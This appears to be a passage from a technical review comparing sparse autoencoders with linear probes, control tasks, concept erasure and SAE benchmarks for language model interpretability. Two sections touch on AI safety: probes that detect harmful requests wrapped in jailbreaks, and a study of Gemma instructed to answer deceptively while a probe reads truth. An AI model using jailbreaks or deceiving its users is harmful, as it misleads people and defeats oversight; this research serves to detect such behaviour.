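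A dictionary that does worse than a probe may still contain all of the model's features. Gemma may have no single feature for "ran on the front page", but a linear probe can detect that property by combining many features, just as it can detect "red triangle" by combining red and triangle. Kantamneni and colleagues also point out that even a dictionary of the model's true features might improve probing only slightly. Their experiments do show that, for most of these properties, someone limited to 128 latents would identify the property less accurately than someone using a plain probe.

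### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar comparison, using probes that detect whether a user is asking for help with something harmful. They combined some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply, and still labelled these harmful. They placed others inside innocent tasks, such as counting the words in the request, and labelled these harmless. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks and innocent tasks not used in training.

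A linear probe at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B was nearly perfect, even on the new kinds of prompt. No single latent could fit even the training examples. A group of about 20 latents fitted them and did well on similar prompts, but did clearly worse on the new kinds.

Part of the gap came from the SAEs' training data, which contained no real chat responses. Further training on chats closed about half of the gap. Linear probes trained on the reconstructions also did significantly worse on the new prompts than probes trained on the original activations, and Smith and colleagues suggest that the SAEs discard relevant information. This is more direct evidence of incompleteness than the failure of single latents, but reconstructions of the new prompts might still contain the information, along a direction that the probe couldn't learn from its training examples. Training a second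 probe on reconstructions of the new prompts would help to distinguish these explanations.

The team couldn't say why no latent matched harmful intent. The model may have no such feature, in which case the SAE worked as intended and the probe combined many simpler concepts. Or the feature may exist and the SAE failed to learn it. Either way, training a probe on a few thousand labelled examples would have been a better way to detect harmful intent than searching the SAE's latents for it.

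Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability, and their team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They said the probing result alone would not have persuaded them, but other groups had similarly disappointing results with unlearning and steering. They still considered SAEs useful for exploring unexplained behaviour and singled out Matryoshka training, which Gemma Scope 2 later used, as a promising improvement.

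### A neutrino telescope

In simulated physics, researchers know the right answers exactly, while deciding whether a request is harmful may require judgement. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) studied PolarBERT, a transformer that estimates the direction of neutrinos from light recorded by IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice. The model summarises each event in an activation of 256 numbers. They trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on these activations, and about 16 latents were active per event.

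This dictionary is close to perfect by two of the four criteria for completeness. Its explained variance is 0.994, and replacing the activation with its reconstruction changed the predicted direction by only 0.65° on average, compared with 56° when using the average activation instead.

A latent counted as a main readout of a yes-or-no property only if its AUROC was at least 0.75 on one set of events and the result replicated on another set. It also had to distinguish positive from negative events that were matched on other variables, such as total light and the number of light pulses. A latent for bright events with little noise met these criteria, with an AUROC of 0.91.

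The activation also indicated how large PolarBERT's error in estimating the direction was likely to be. A linear probe distinguished the quarter of events with the largest errors from the quarter with the smallest, at an AUROC of 0.925. A classifier that used five ordinary measurements of each event reached 0.787, so the activation contained information beyond those measurements. No single latent passed validation for this task.

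The study's results for the shape of events suggest how this can happen in a dictionary with almost no reconstruction error. The first three columns of numbers are the $R^2$ of linear predictions, and the last is the number of latents that gave at least 90% of the full dictionary's score.

| Property | Whole activation | All latents | Best single latent | Latents for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.36 | 32 |
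| Straightness | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 128 |
| Vertical spread | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 256 |
| Concentration of light | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 256 |

For three of the four properties, the dictionary kept all the linearly decodable information but spread it over dozens or hundreds of latents. These counts are upper limits, because the selection method might have missed a smaller set. As with harmful intent, PolarBERT may have no single feature for straightness or its own error. If so, a correct inventory wouldn't list one, and a reader would still need a probe to find the property.

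Principal component analysis, a simpler unsupervised method, did slightly better than the SAE at identifying noise-dominated events. The tenth principal component of the activations had an AUROC of 0.847, compared with 0.840 for the best latent. The SAE did better on clean events, where its latent scored 0.911 and the same component scored 0.846. When Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues retrained the SAE with different random seeds, a latent for bright, clean events passed every check in three of four runs, but the one for noise-dominated events did so in only one.

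The results also depended on the layer. One latent at layer 2 identified an event's depth in the detector with an AUROC of 0.986, but no latent at layer 8, the final layer, exceeded 0.598. The researchers therefore warn against treating a dictionary for one layer as a complete list of what the whole network represents.

### Concepts nobody has labelled

Defenders of SAEs reply that these comparisons test the wrong skill. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) grants that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts. But probing tasks require researchers to supply the concept, which is what discovery is meant to find. Someone auditing a model for unfair decisions may want to learn which unsuspected concepts influence its decisions, and medical researchers may want to find unknown predictors of illness.

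The negative studies partly support this view. Smith and colleagues noticed from SAE latents that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with a bracket, and corrected this before comparing the methods. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that distinguished human from AI-written text with an AUROC of 0.82, apparently by responding to punctuation. The AI texts in that dataset more often ended with a full stop, and the human ones with a space.

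Another latent seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences but often didn't match the labels in CoLA, an established grammar dataset. Many of those labels looked wrong. In a sample of 1,000, the majority vote of three language models differed from the CoLA label 25% of the time.

In both datasets, however, logistic regression could have led to the same discovery. When the researchers ran the human-or-AI probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. The probe needed labels for human and AI text, but not for punctuation. SAEs may still have an advantage, because a probe produces one direction that can mix several causes, while a dictionary can list them separately. The single latent was also more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled CoLA sentences.

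There is a reasonable case for using SAEs as tools of discovery, but it doesn't support the claim that they give a complete account of what a model represents, because the model may represent a concept even when no latent is found for it.

Comparisons with labelled concepts can't establish completeness either. As in the board games, they can reveal a missing property only if somebody thought to label it. They may also underestimate what a dictionary captures, since most of the 1,024 latents in the neutrino study matched none of the concepts the researchers tried.

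### Control tasks for probes

These comparisons use the probe as the standard, so the probe's own score needs checking. One check is to probe a network with random weights. Another, used by Hewitt and Liang (2019) in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, is to randomise the labels. They studied part-of-speech probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same in every sentence. If "cat" gets the tag "verb", every "cat" counts as a verb.

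Grammar is no help with these random tags. A probe can succeed only by recognising the word and remembering its tag from training. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

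The large MLP is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on real tags but far better at memorising arbitrary ones. Its accuracy on real tags is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo organises words by part of speech. Shrinking the MLP to 10 hidden units made it memorise less and barely lowered its accuracy. Dropout, the usual way to constrain such probes, did not reliably help.

Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because individual words are easier to identify from the first layer.

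Critics doubt that random tags measure what they should. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel and colleagues object that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but always has the same tag in the control task. The best strategy for the control task is simply to memorise each word's tag, so the task is a poor imitation of a language task.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. This made it the worst of the probes compared by selectivity, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. Selectivity can mislead because accuracy on random tags depends on the activations as well as the probe. Activations that identify each word clearly make random tags easier to learn, even for a simple probe.

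*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) takes another approach and measures how short a message could convey the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that has to memorise many arbitrary cases needs a longer message, even if its final accuracy is high.

Researchers still use control tasks, often adapted to a particular confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether inserting an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position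 alone can't explain their results.

### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

Korznikov and colleagues built a comparable control for SAEs, to go with their synthetic experiment. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B while restricting one part of each SAE to random values:

- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' directions are random and never change. Training adjusts only the encoder and biases.
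- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine what each latent responds to are random and fixed. Training adjusts the thresholds and the decoder.

The reported gaps between fully trained SAEs and the frozen baselines are small. On the interpretability test, which checks how accurately one can predict when a latent is active from its description, the frozen baselines scored 0.87 and fully trained SAEs 0.90. In sparse probing, which uses the best single latent for a labelled concept, the frozen baselines scored 0.69 and fully trained SAEs 0.72. If the usual scores measured how well an SAE had learned the model's features, full training should have given a large advantage.

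The causal editing test transfers latent values from one subject to another, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language spoken there. On this test, the frozen baseline scored 0.73 and the fully trained SAE scored 0.72.

These comparisons use more than one frozen design. The table shows averages over three training runs for one architecture, BatchTopK, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 160 latents active at a time.

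| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No frozen design matches full training on every measure. The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder, and the 0.73 for editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder. Across layers, models and architectures, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-latent probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three runs per SAE, the tests may have missed real differences in the remaining comparisons.

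### How random the frozen dictionaries are

The baselines also learn more than the word "frozen" suggests. A soft-frozen direction of length 1 can have the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $r$ is the random starting direction and $u$ is any direction perpendicular to it. In Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, a random $r$ is almost perpendicular to any given feature, so training can choose $u$ to lie almost exactly along that feature. The latent's direction then has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with the feature, whereas the closest of 73,728 random directions would typically reach about 0.1. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of coming within 0.8 of an arbitrary feature. That is correct, but a similarity of 0.6 may be enough for a successful edit.

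Probing and interpretability scores depend on the latents' values, which the encoder computes. An SAE with a frozen decoder still has a trained encoder, so its good probing score doesn't show that random latents would do as well. Freezing the encoder is a stricter test. On the probing task, the fully trained SAE scored 0.22 above chance (0.5), and the SAE with a frozen encoder scored 0.14 above. Only about 30% of the latents in the frozen-encoder SAE had interpretability scores above 0.7.

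Causal editing also depends on the decoder directions. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score 0.5. With fully random directions the score was 0.55, far below the trained SAE's 0.72. At layer 19, the trained SAE itself scored only 0.51, so a small gap there is weak evidence about whether its directions are better than random ones.

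The baselines nevertheless expose a serious weakness in the scores. An SAE with random decoder directions achieved a probing accuracy of 0.69, so that score alone is weak evidence that a dictionary has isolated a concept. Among 73,728 latents, some will correlate with almost any broad concept. A random encoder direction can also pick out a recognisable group of texts if the model's activations for similar texts are already close together. A language model could then describe the latent accurately, even though the structure would come mostly from the activations rather than the dictionary.

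Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the metrics rather than a verdict on SAEs. Two dictionaries can get the same score for different reasons, so a small gap between a trained SAE and a random baseline doesn't prove that the trained SAE learned no features. In the chess experiments, SAEs had much higher coverage on the trained model than on a random one, which would be hard to explain if SAEs only exploited chance correlations.

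Other measures of interpretability may be no more reliable. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that several common scores for SAEs on image models did not correlate with one another or with an automated score that the researchers had checked in a user study. If a new SAE scored far above all three frozen designs, that would be better evidence of learned features than a high score alone, but it would not show how many features the dictionary lacks.

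## Intervention experiments on the features a readout finds

A high probing score shows only that a property is decodable, even if the score holds up against a control task. To find out whether the model uses the property, researchers change the activation and measure what happens to the output. The quality of the result depends on how well the edit changes that property without changing others. Researchers can run these experiments only on features that a readout has already found.

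### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, wanted to know which grammatical properties BERT, a language model from 2018, needs for predicting words. They removed one property at a time from the activations with a procedure called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Project the activations onto the space perpendicular to the probe's weight vectors, so that this probe has nothing left to work with.
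3. Train a new probe on the projected activations, and repeat until the latest probe is at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Run the rest of the model on the projected activations and compare its predictions with the original ones.

Almost any damage to an activation makes predictions worse, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions. The table shows results for BERT's last layer. Before any removal, BERT's accuracy was about 94%, which is high because its input included the word it had to predict.

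| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relations | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech (detailed) | 90% | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Named entities | 94% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 22 | 94% | 94% |

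A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, yet removing this information didn't harm word prediction. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the harm from removing a property was close to zero. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the phrase boundary result shows that a layer can contain decodable information that the rest of the model doesn't need. BERT may have used the boundaries in earlier layers, since removing them did the most harm in the middle layers in a version of the experiment that hid the word being predicted.

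The result for dependency relations is harder to interpret. INLP removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random ones did almost as much damage. As another control, the researchers gave the correct labels back to the model and trained its output layer to use them. Word accuracy returned to normal or nearly normal for the other properties, but only to 74% for dependency relations, so INLP must have removed other information too.

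Removing information about coarse parts of speech had more specific effects. In some sentences, BERT predicted "rotate" for a hidden "and" and "say" for a hidden "of". It predicted a noun or verb for 3,982 of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, up from 200 before the removal. General damage to the activation would probably not have produced such a clear pattern.

### Erasing a property in one step

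*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, replaces INLP's loop with a formula. It proves that, under the usual convex training losses, no linear probe can beat constant guessing exactly when the average activation is the same for every label. Equal averages are sufficient because a linear probe's expected loss is never lower than it would be if every activation equalled the average for its label. If those averages are all equal, the probe can't distinguish the labels.

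Among all the linear edits (plus a constant) that make the averages equal, LEACE changes the activations least in mean squared distance. For a yes-or-no property, its formula reduces to

$$r(h) = h - s(h)\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the two averages. The score $s(h)$ comes from a least-squares linear probe, centred on zero and scaled so that moving the activation by $\delta$ raises it by 1. The scores of the two averages therefore differ by 1, and subtracting $s(h)\,\delta$ closes the gap between them.

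In the earlier worked example, the French feature had the value 2 and the question feature had the value 1. Because their directions overlap, projecting out the French direction would remove 2.48 times that direction. If the two features occur independently, LEACE would remove 2 times the French direction, apart from a constant, and leave the question feature unchanged.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that LEACE removes at most one direction for a yes-or-no property, and that a linear score can still be informative, as measured by AUROC, when the two classes have equal averages. Suppose all negative examples have the value 0 along some direction, while three-quarters of the positive examples have the value −1 and the rest have the value 3. Both classes average 0, but a score that ranks low values first would place a random positive example ahead of a random negative one 75% of the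 time, for an AUROC of 0.75.

Nonlinear information can survive linear erasure completely. In the two-number example, the average activation is (0, 0) both when $a$ and $b$ are equal and when they differ, so using LEACE to erase "equal" would change nothing, and an MLP layer could still compute the property. Elazar and colleagues saw signs of such recovery in BERT. When they removed coarse part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. The later layers may have rebuilt the property from nonlinear traces, or from the special tokens, which the researchers had not edited. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical edit can block every nonlinear probe without doing wider damage, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose.

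The choice of erasure method can change the conclusion about which layers use a feature. On BERT, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left parts of speech slightly decodable, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Erasure with INLP did the most harm at layer 6. LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and the most at layer 11, so the harm from INLP at layer 6 probably came largely from removing other information.

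Because LEACE is gentler, researchers can apply it at every layer, a procedure called concept scrubbing. Scrubbing parts of speech from LLaMA 7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69, so the model clearly depends on linearly decodable part-of-speech information. But scrubbing raised Pythia 12B's loss from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 from predicting with token frequencies alone. A model that had lost only parts of speech should still be able to use token frequencies, so some of this damage must have another cause.

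### Complete and selective edits

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure two requirements for an edit of this kind. Completeness is the extent to which it changes the targeted property, and selectivity is the extent to which it leaves other properties alone. They train validation probes on data that played no part in designing the edit, then compare the probabilities these probes give:

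$$C = 1 - \text{TV}(p_{\text{after}},\ p_{\text{goal}}), \qquad S = 1 - \frac{\text{TV}(q_{\text{after}},\ q_{\text{before}})}{m}$$

TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical sets of probabilities and 1 for sets with no overlap. Here $p$ is the set of probabilities for the targeted property, $q$ is the set for another property, and $m$ is the largest possible change in $q$. If the edit should turn singular into plural, the goal is a probability of 1 for plural. If it should remove grammatical number, the goal is equal probabilities for singular and plural, and the researchers rescale $C$ so that it still runs from 0 to 1. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores.

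Completeness here describes an edit to one property, so an edit can score 1 even if the readout that suggested it misses most of the model's features. Selectivity here also differs from Hewitt and Liang's measure, which compares a probe's accuracy on real labels with its accuracy on random ones.

The test used BERT and sentences such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb should be "locks" and not "lock". The target was the number of the subject ("boy"), and the property to preserve was the number of the noun before the gap ("keys"). These are the scores at the last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

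| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | linear, to the opposite value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | nonlinear, to the opposite value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | nonlinear, to the opposite value | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | nonlinear, to the opposite value | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
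| RLACE | linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

No edit method is both fully complete and fully selective. Strengthening an edit makes it more complete, but past a certain point it becomes less selective. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that this is a problem for nonlinear edits in particular, because when a powerful edit changes the model's behaviour, researchers can't easily tell whether the cause was the change to the targeted property or unintended changes to others.

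AlterRep uses the same linear classifiers as INLP, but pushes each activation across their decision boundaries instead of projecting it onto them. At most settings, it reduced BERT's accuracy on the verbs from 98.6% almost to zero. INLP is meant to remove grammatical number, but afterward the validation probe still gave either singular or plural a probability above 80% on average. Canby and colleagues suggest that removal may not make sense as a goal for this feature. "Boy" has a natural counterpart in "boys", but every subject in an English sentence has a grammatical number, so the validation probes were never trained on activations like those that removal should produce. INLP's low score may therefore be due to the validation probe as much as to the edit.

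The ranking also depends on the layer. Nonlinear edits were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. This would be expected if the model encodes grammatical number linearly only near its linear output layer. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied the same scores to Llama 3 8B and Pythia-70M, and reports a new method with perfect completeness and better reliability than AlterRep, FGSM and PGD on nearly all of its tests.

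A selectivity score covers only the properties that researchers think to check, and the BERT experiment covered only one. An edit could damage many unmeasured properties and still score 1.

### A truth probe split into latents

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used an SAE in *Decodability is Not Causality* to examine which parts of a probe's direction affect behaviour. They gave the chat version of Gemma 2 9B 1,600 factual statements about subjects such as cities and inventors, and instructed it to answer deceptively with "True" or "False". A linear probe at layer 20 distinguished true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

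A linear probe on an SAE's reconstruction is also a linear probe on its latents, so a latent with value $z_i$ and direction $d_i$ adds $z_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$ to the score of a probe with weights $w$. The researchers ranked all 16,384 latents by the size of $w \cdot d_i$, which measures how closely a latent's direction lines up with the probe. They also ranked them by the average size of the gradient, which measures how much a small change in the latent's value would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 latents on the two lists had 12 in common, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. The overlap stayed between 11% and 14% for lists of 16 to 200 latents.

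Next they ablated latents by subtracting $z_i d_i$ from the activation, which leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in place. Ablating 16 of the latents near the top of both lists, which they call shared, flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements, and ablating 54 flipped it on 27%. Ablating sets of the same size flipped about 6% for latents that ranked highly only for the probe, and 1% for random latents. The model gave valid answers throughout.

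A further comparison used sets of 16 latents and five runs of 600 statements each:

| Ablated | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Latents chosen for their actual contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared latents | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Latents best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Latents with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random latents | 0.8% | 0.00 |

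Removing the whole probe direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the model uses that direction, and 16 well-chosen latents have nearly as much effect. Alignment alone is a poor way to choose latents because it ignores the latent's value $z_i$. A latent can point exactly along the probe and never be active on these statements. The 12% overlap is therefore good evidence against inferring causes from a probe's weights, but it doesn't show that the probe detected something irrelevant.

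The flips didn't make the model more honest. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flips were from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The share of flips peaked at 31% with 96 shared latents ablated and dropped to 10% with 126, because the lowest-ranked latents pushed the answer the other way.

Removing the whole truth direction left more than 80% of answers unchanged. The experiment can't show whether the model favored those answers too strongly for the edit to change them, or whether it relied on other features or on information at other tokens.

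Tiwari and colleagues studied one model at one layer, with one SAE and one main task. When they chose the latents on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap between shared and probe-only latents narrowed to 12.2% versus 8.5%. The SAE's reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the real activations and missed about a fifth of the signal, measured by squared error. Testing the latents would miss anything the probe or the model used in that fifth.

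### Discovery scores and intervention effects

Researchers often choose SAE latents by how well their values correlate with a behaviour, then steer or ablate those latents. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows why choosing latents this way can fail. Suppose an activation has two numbers that are always equal, $h = (x, x)$, and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first number predicts the output perfectly and implies that raising this number by 1 will raise the output by 1, but editing it does not change the output.

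No amount of data from ordinary inputs would reveal the mistake, because the two numbers never differ. More generally, if an edit moves activations in a direction along which the observed ones don't vary, the observations are compatible with any effect at all, unless researchers assume more about how the output depends on the activation. For a model whose weights are available, gradients supply the missing information. The first-order effect of an edit $\Delta(h)$ on an output $F(h)$ is the average of

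$$\Delta(h) \cdot \nabla F(h)$$

over the prompts, and one backward pass per prompt is enough to compute it.

Guo and colleagues tested this on SAEs for GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, using tasks such as recalling capitals and adding numbers. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model. A linear probe did so in 17–35%. The probe's accuracy was below the 50% expected by chance partly because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. The probe used only the last token, and many of the latents were active only at earlier ones.

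For example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that one discovery method ranked first barely changed this probability, while ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The researchers picked this example afterwards to illustrate the point, so it doesn't show how often a lower-ranked latent has a larger effect.

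These results are compatible with those of Tiwari and colleagues, who found that ablating the latents with the largest gradients flipped few answers. Tiwari and colleagues averaged the size of the gradient alone, whereas Guo and colleagues multiply the gradient by the edit, and an ablation is a large edit only if the latent is active. Guo and colleagues' method was nearly exact for small steps, but when they pushed latents to five times their highest observed value, most predictions were off by more than half. They still recommend discovery scores for finding candidates, provided that researchers test each candidate's effect separately.

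### Supervised dictionaries as a yardstick

When researchers understand a task well, they can build a dictionary by hand and compare an SAE with it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) did this in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* for sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". They described each sentence by three attributes: the name that occurs once, the name that occurs twice, and which of the two comes first.

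For each value of an attribute, such as John for the repeated name, the supervised direction is the average activation over sentences with that value minus the average over all sentences. The reconstruction is the overall average plus three such directions. To change John to another name, a researcher subtracts John's direction and adds the other name's. The ideal edit inserts activations from a sentence with the other value. The model's predictions after the two kinds of edit matched more than 80% of the time.

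With SAEs trained only on sentences of this kind, the researchers could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the name that occurs once, but they had to edit more latents. SAEs trained on general web text often required edits to 32 latents or more, and did about as well as SAEs trained on the task with random, frozen decoder directions. The researchers hadn't tuned their SAEs thoroughly, so better ones might narrow the gap.

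One attention head uses both names, and ablating either has a similar effect on the model's answer. Yet across a wide range of settings, the SAEs also learned latents for many of the names that occur once but few for the names that are repeated. Makelov and colleagues call this omission feature occlusion. The supervised directions for the repeated names were slightly shorter than those for the other names, and shrinking the other name's contribution to the activations led the SAEs to learn more latents for the repeated names.

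If they had edited only the SAE's latents, they would have confirmed that the head uses one name and might never have tested the other. They found the omission because the supervised dictionary gave them a list that didn't come from the SAE.

### Removing everything outside the readout

Researchers can also look for omissions without such a list, by removing everything that the readout doesn't contain. Makelov and colleagues describe a pair of tests. To test whether a reconstruction is sufficient, they replace the activation $h$ with $\hat{h}$. To test whether it is necessary, they keep only the leftover and add the average activation:

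$$h_{\text{leftover}} = \bar{h} + (h - \hat{h})$$

If the model performs as badly with the average plus the leftover as with the average alone, the leftover contains nothing useful for the task. The tests resemble those for faithfulness and completeness in research on circuits, the sets of model components that together carry out a task.

The sufficiency test makes the same substitution used to measure loss recovered, but on a single task. It can reveal an omission even if nobody knows what is missing. The necessity test can catch omissions that the sufficiency test misses. For example, suppose a model stores a feature twice and later layers can use either copy. A dictionary that captures only one copy would pass the sufficiency test, but the model would also perform well on what the dictionary leaves out, which shows that the second copy is there.

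On the name task, SAEs trained on the task scored clearly lower on sufficiency and necessity than the supervised dictionary, and SAEs trained on web text scored lower still. In a stricter version of the test, Makelov and colleagues removed the latents that didn't match any description with an F1 score of at least 0.6. The remaining interpretable latents, plus the reconstruction error, often preserved much of the model's performance.

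Neither test identifies the missing feature, and both cover only the behaviour researchers measure. A dictionary could pass both tests on the name task and still lack every feature the model needs for arithmetic.

A failed test can also be a false alarm, because the edited activation may be one that no input would produce. Suppose the next layer of the two-number model computes $a b^2$. Since $b$ is always +1 or −1, $b^2$ is 1 and the output is $a$. The account that lists only $a$ therefore contains everything that determines the output, but it fails the test because replacing $b$ with its average of 0 makes the output 0 on every input. Something similar may have happened to Pythia 12B when scrubbing made its predictions worse than those based on token frequencies alone.

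Researchers can reduce this problem by using the leftover from another input instead of an average. In the example, $b$ would still be +1 or −1, so $a b^2$ would stay correct, while an output that depended on the sign of $b$ would change about half the time. This works because $a$ and $b$ are independent. In a language model, the leftover often depends on the rest of the activation, as Engels and colleagues showed by predicting much of the SAE error linearly. Adding the error from one text to the reconstruction of another may again produce an activation that the model would never compute.

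## What validation a claim of completeness would need

Researchers usually judge a dictionary by its benchmark scores, which can be noisy and can measure something other than how well the latents match a model's features. A claim of completeness also needs an estimate of what the tests would have missed, which benchmark scores don't provide.

### Are the benchmarks sound?

SAEBench is the most widely used suite of tests for SAEs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of its tests, starting with their noise. He ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE and changed only the random seed of the test, so any difference between the runs was noise. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs tested once each have to differ by about

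$$2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

before the difference is significant at the 95% level. The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both scores are noisy. The factor is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$.

For the standard test of probing with a single latent, this threshold is 0.035. Korznikov and colleagues found a gap of 0.03 between fully trained SAEs and those with a frozen random decoder. They averaged over three training runs, which reduces the noise, but a single run of each would not have been enough to tell whether the two kinds of SAE differ.

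A test can also be precise but measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five architectures on synthetic data from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, where the features are known. He compared the SAEs' ranking on each test with their ranking by MCC, the average similarity between latents and the planted feature directions.

The spurious correlation removal (SCR) test trains a probe on biased data, such as a dataset in which all the doctors are men. It then ablates the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. The targeted probe perturbation (TPP) test ablates the latents that matter most for one class, such as one profession, and checks whether probes for the other classes still work.

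| Test | Smallest reliable difference | Rank correlation with MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, 1 latent | 0.035 | 0.70 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.031 | 0.65 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.086 | −0.64 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.039 | 0.60 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.016 | not testable |
| Causal editing | 0.004 | not testable |

SCR with 500 latents gave better dictionaries worse scores. With 10 latents, it ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones, even though its result in the table looks acceptable. TPP with 500 latents had an even higher correlation (0.71) when tested on features too rare for the SAEs to have latents for, so it probably doesn't measure what it should. With 500 latents, both scores also fell during training. Chanin advises researchers to stop using SCR and TPP. The last two tests in the table need real text or a real language model, so he couldn't check them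 against planted features.

Probing did best, especially a version that uses the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues. But probing scores hit a ceiling, so even a mediocre dictionary can score almost perfectly. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE detected single planted features with an accuracy above 0.99, although their MCC values ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

The tests also often fail to distinguish similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma 2 2B, with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores clearly distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the remaining 27, a different variant scored best with each seed.

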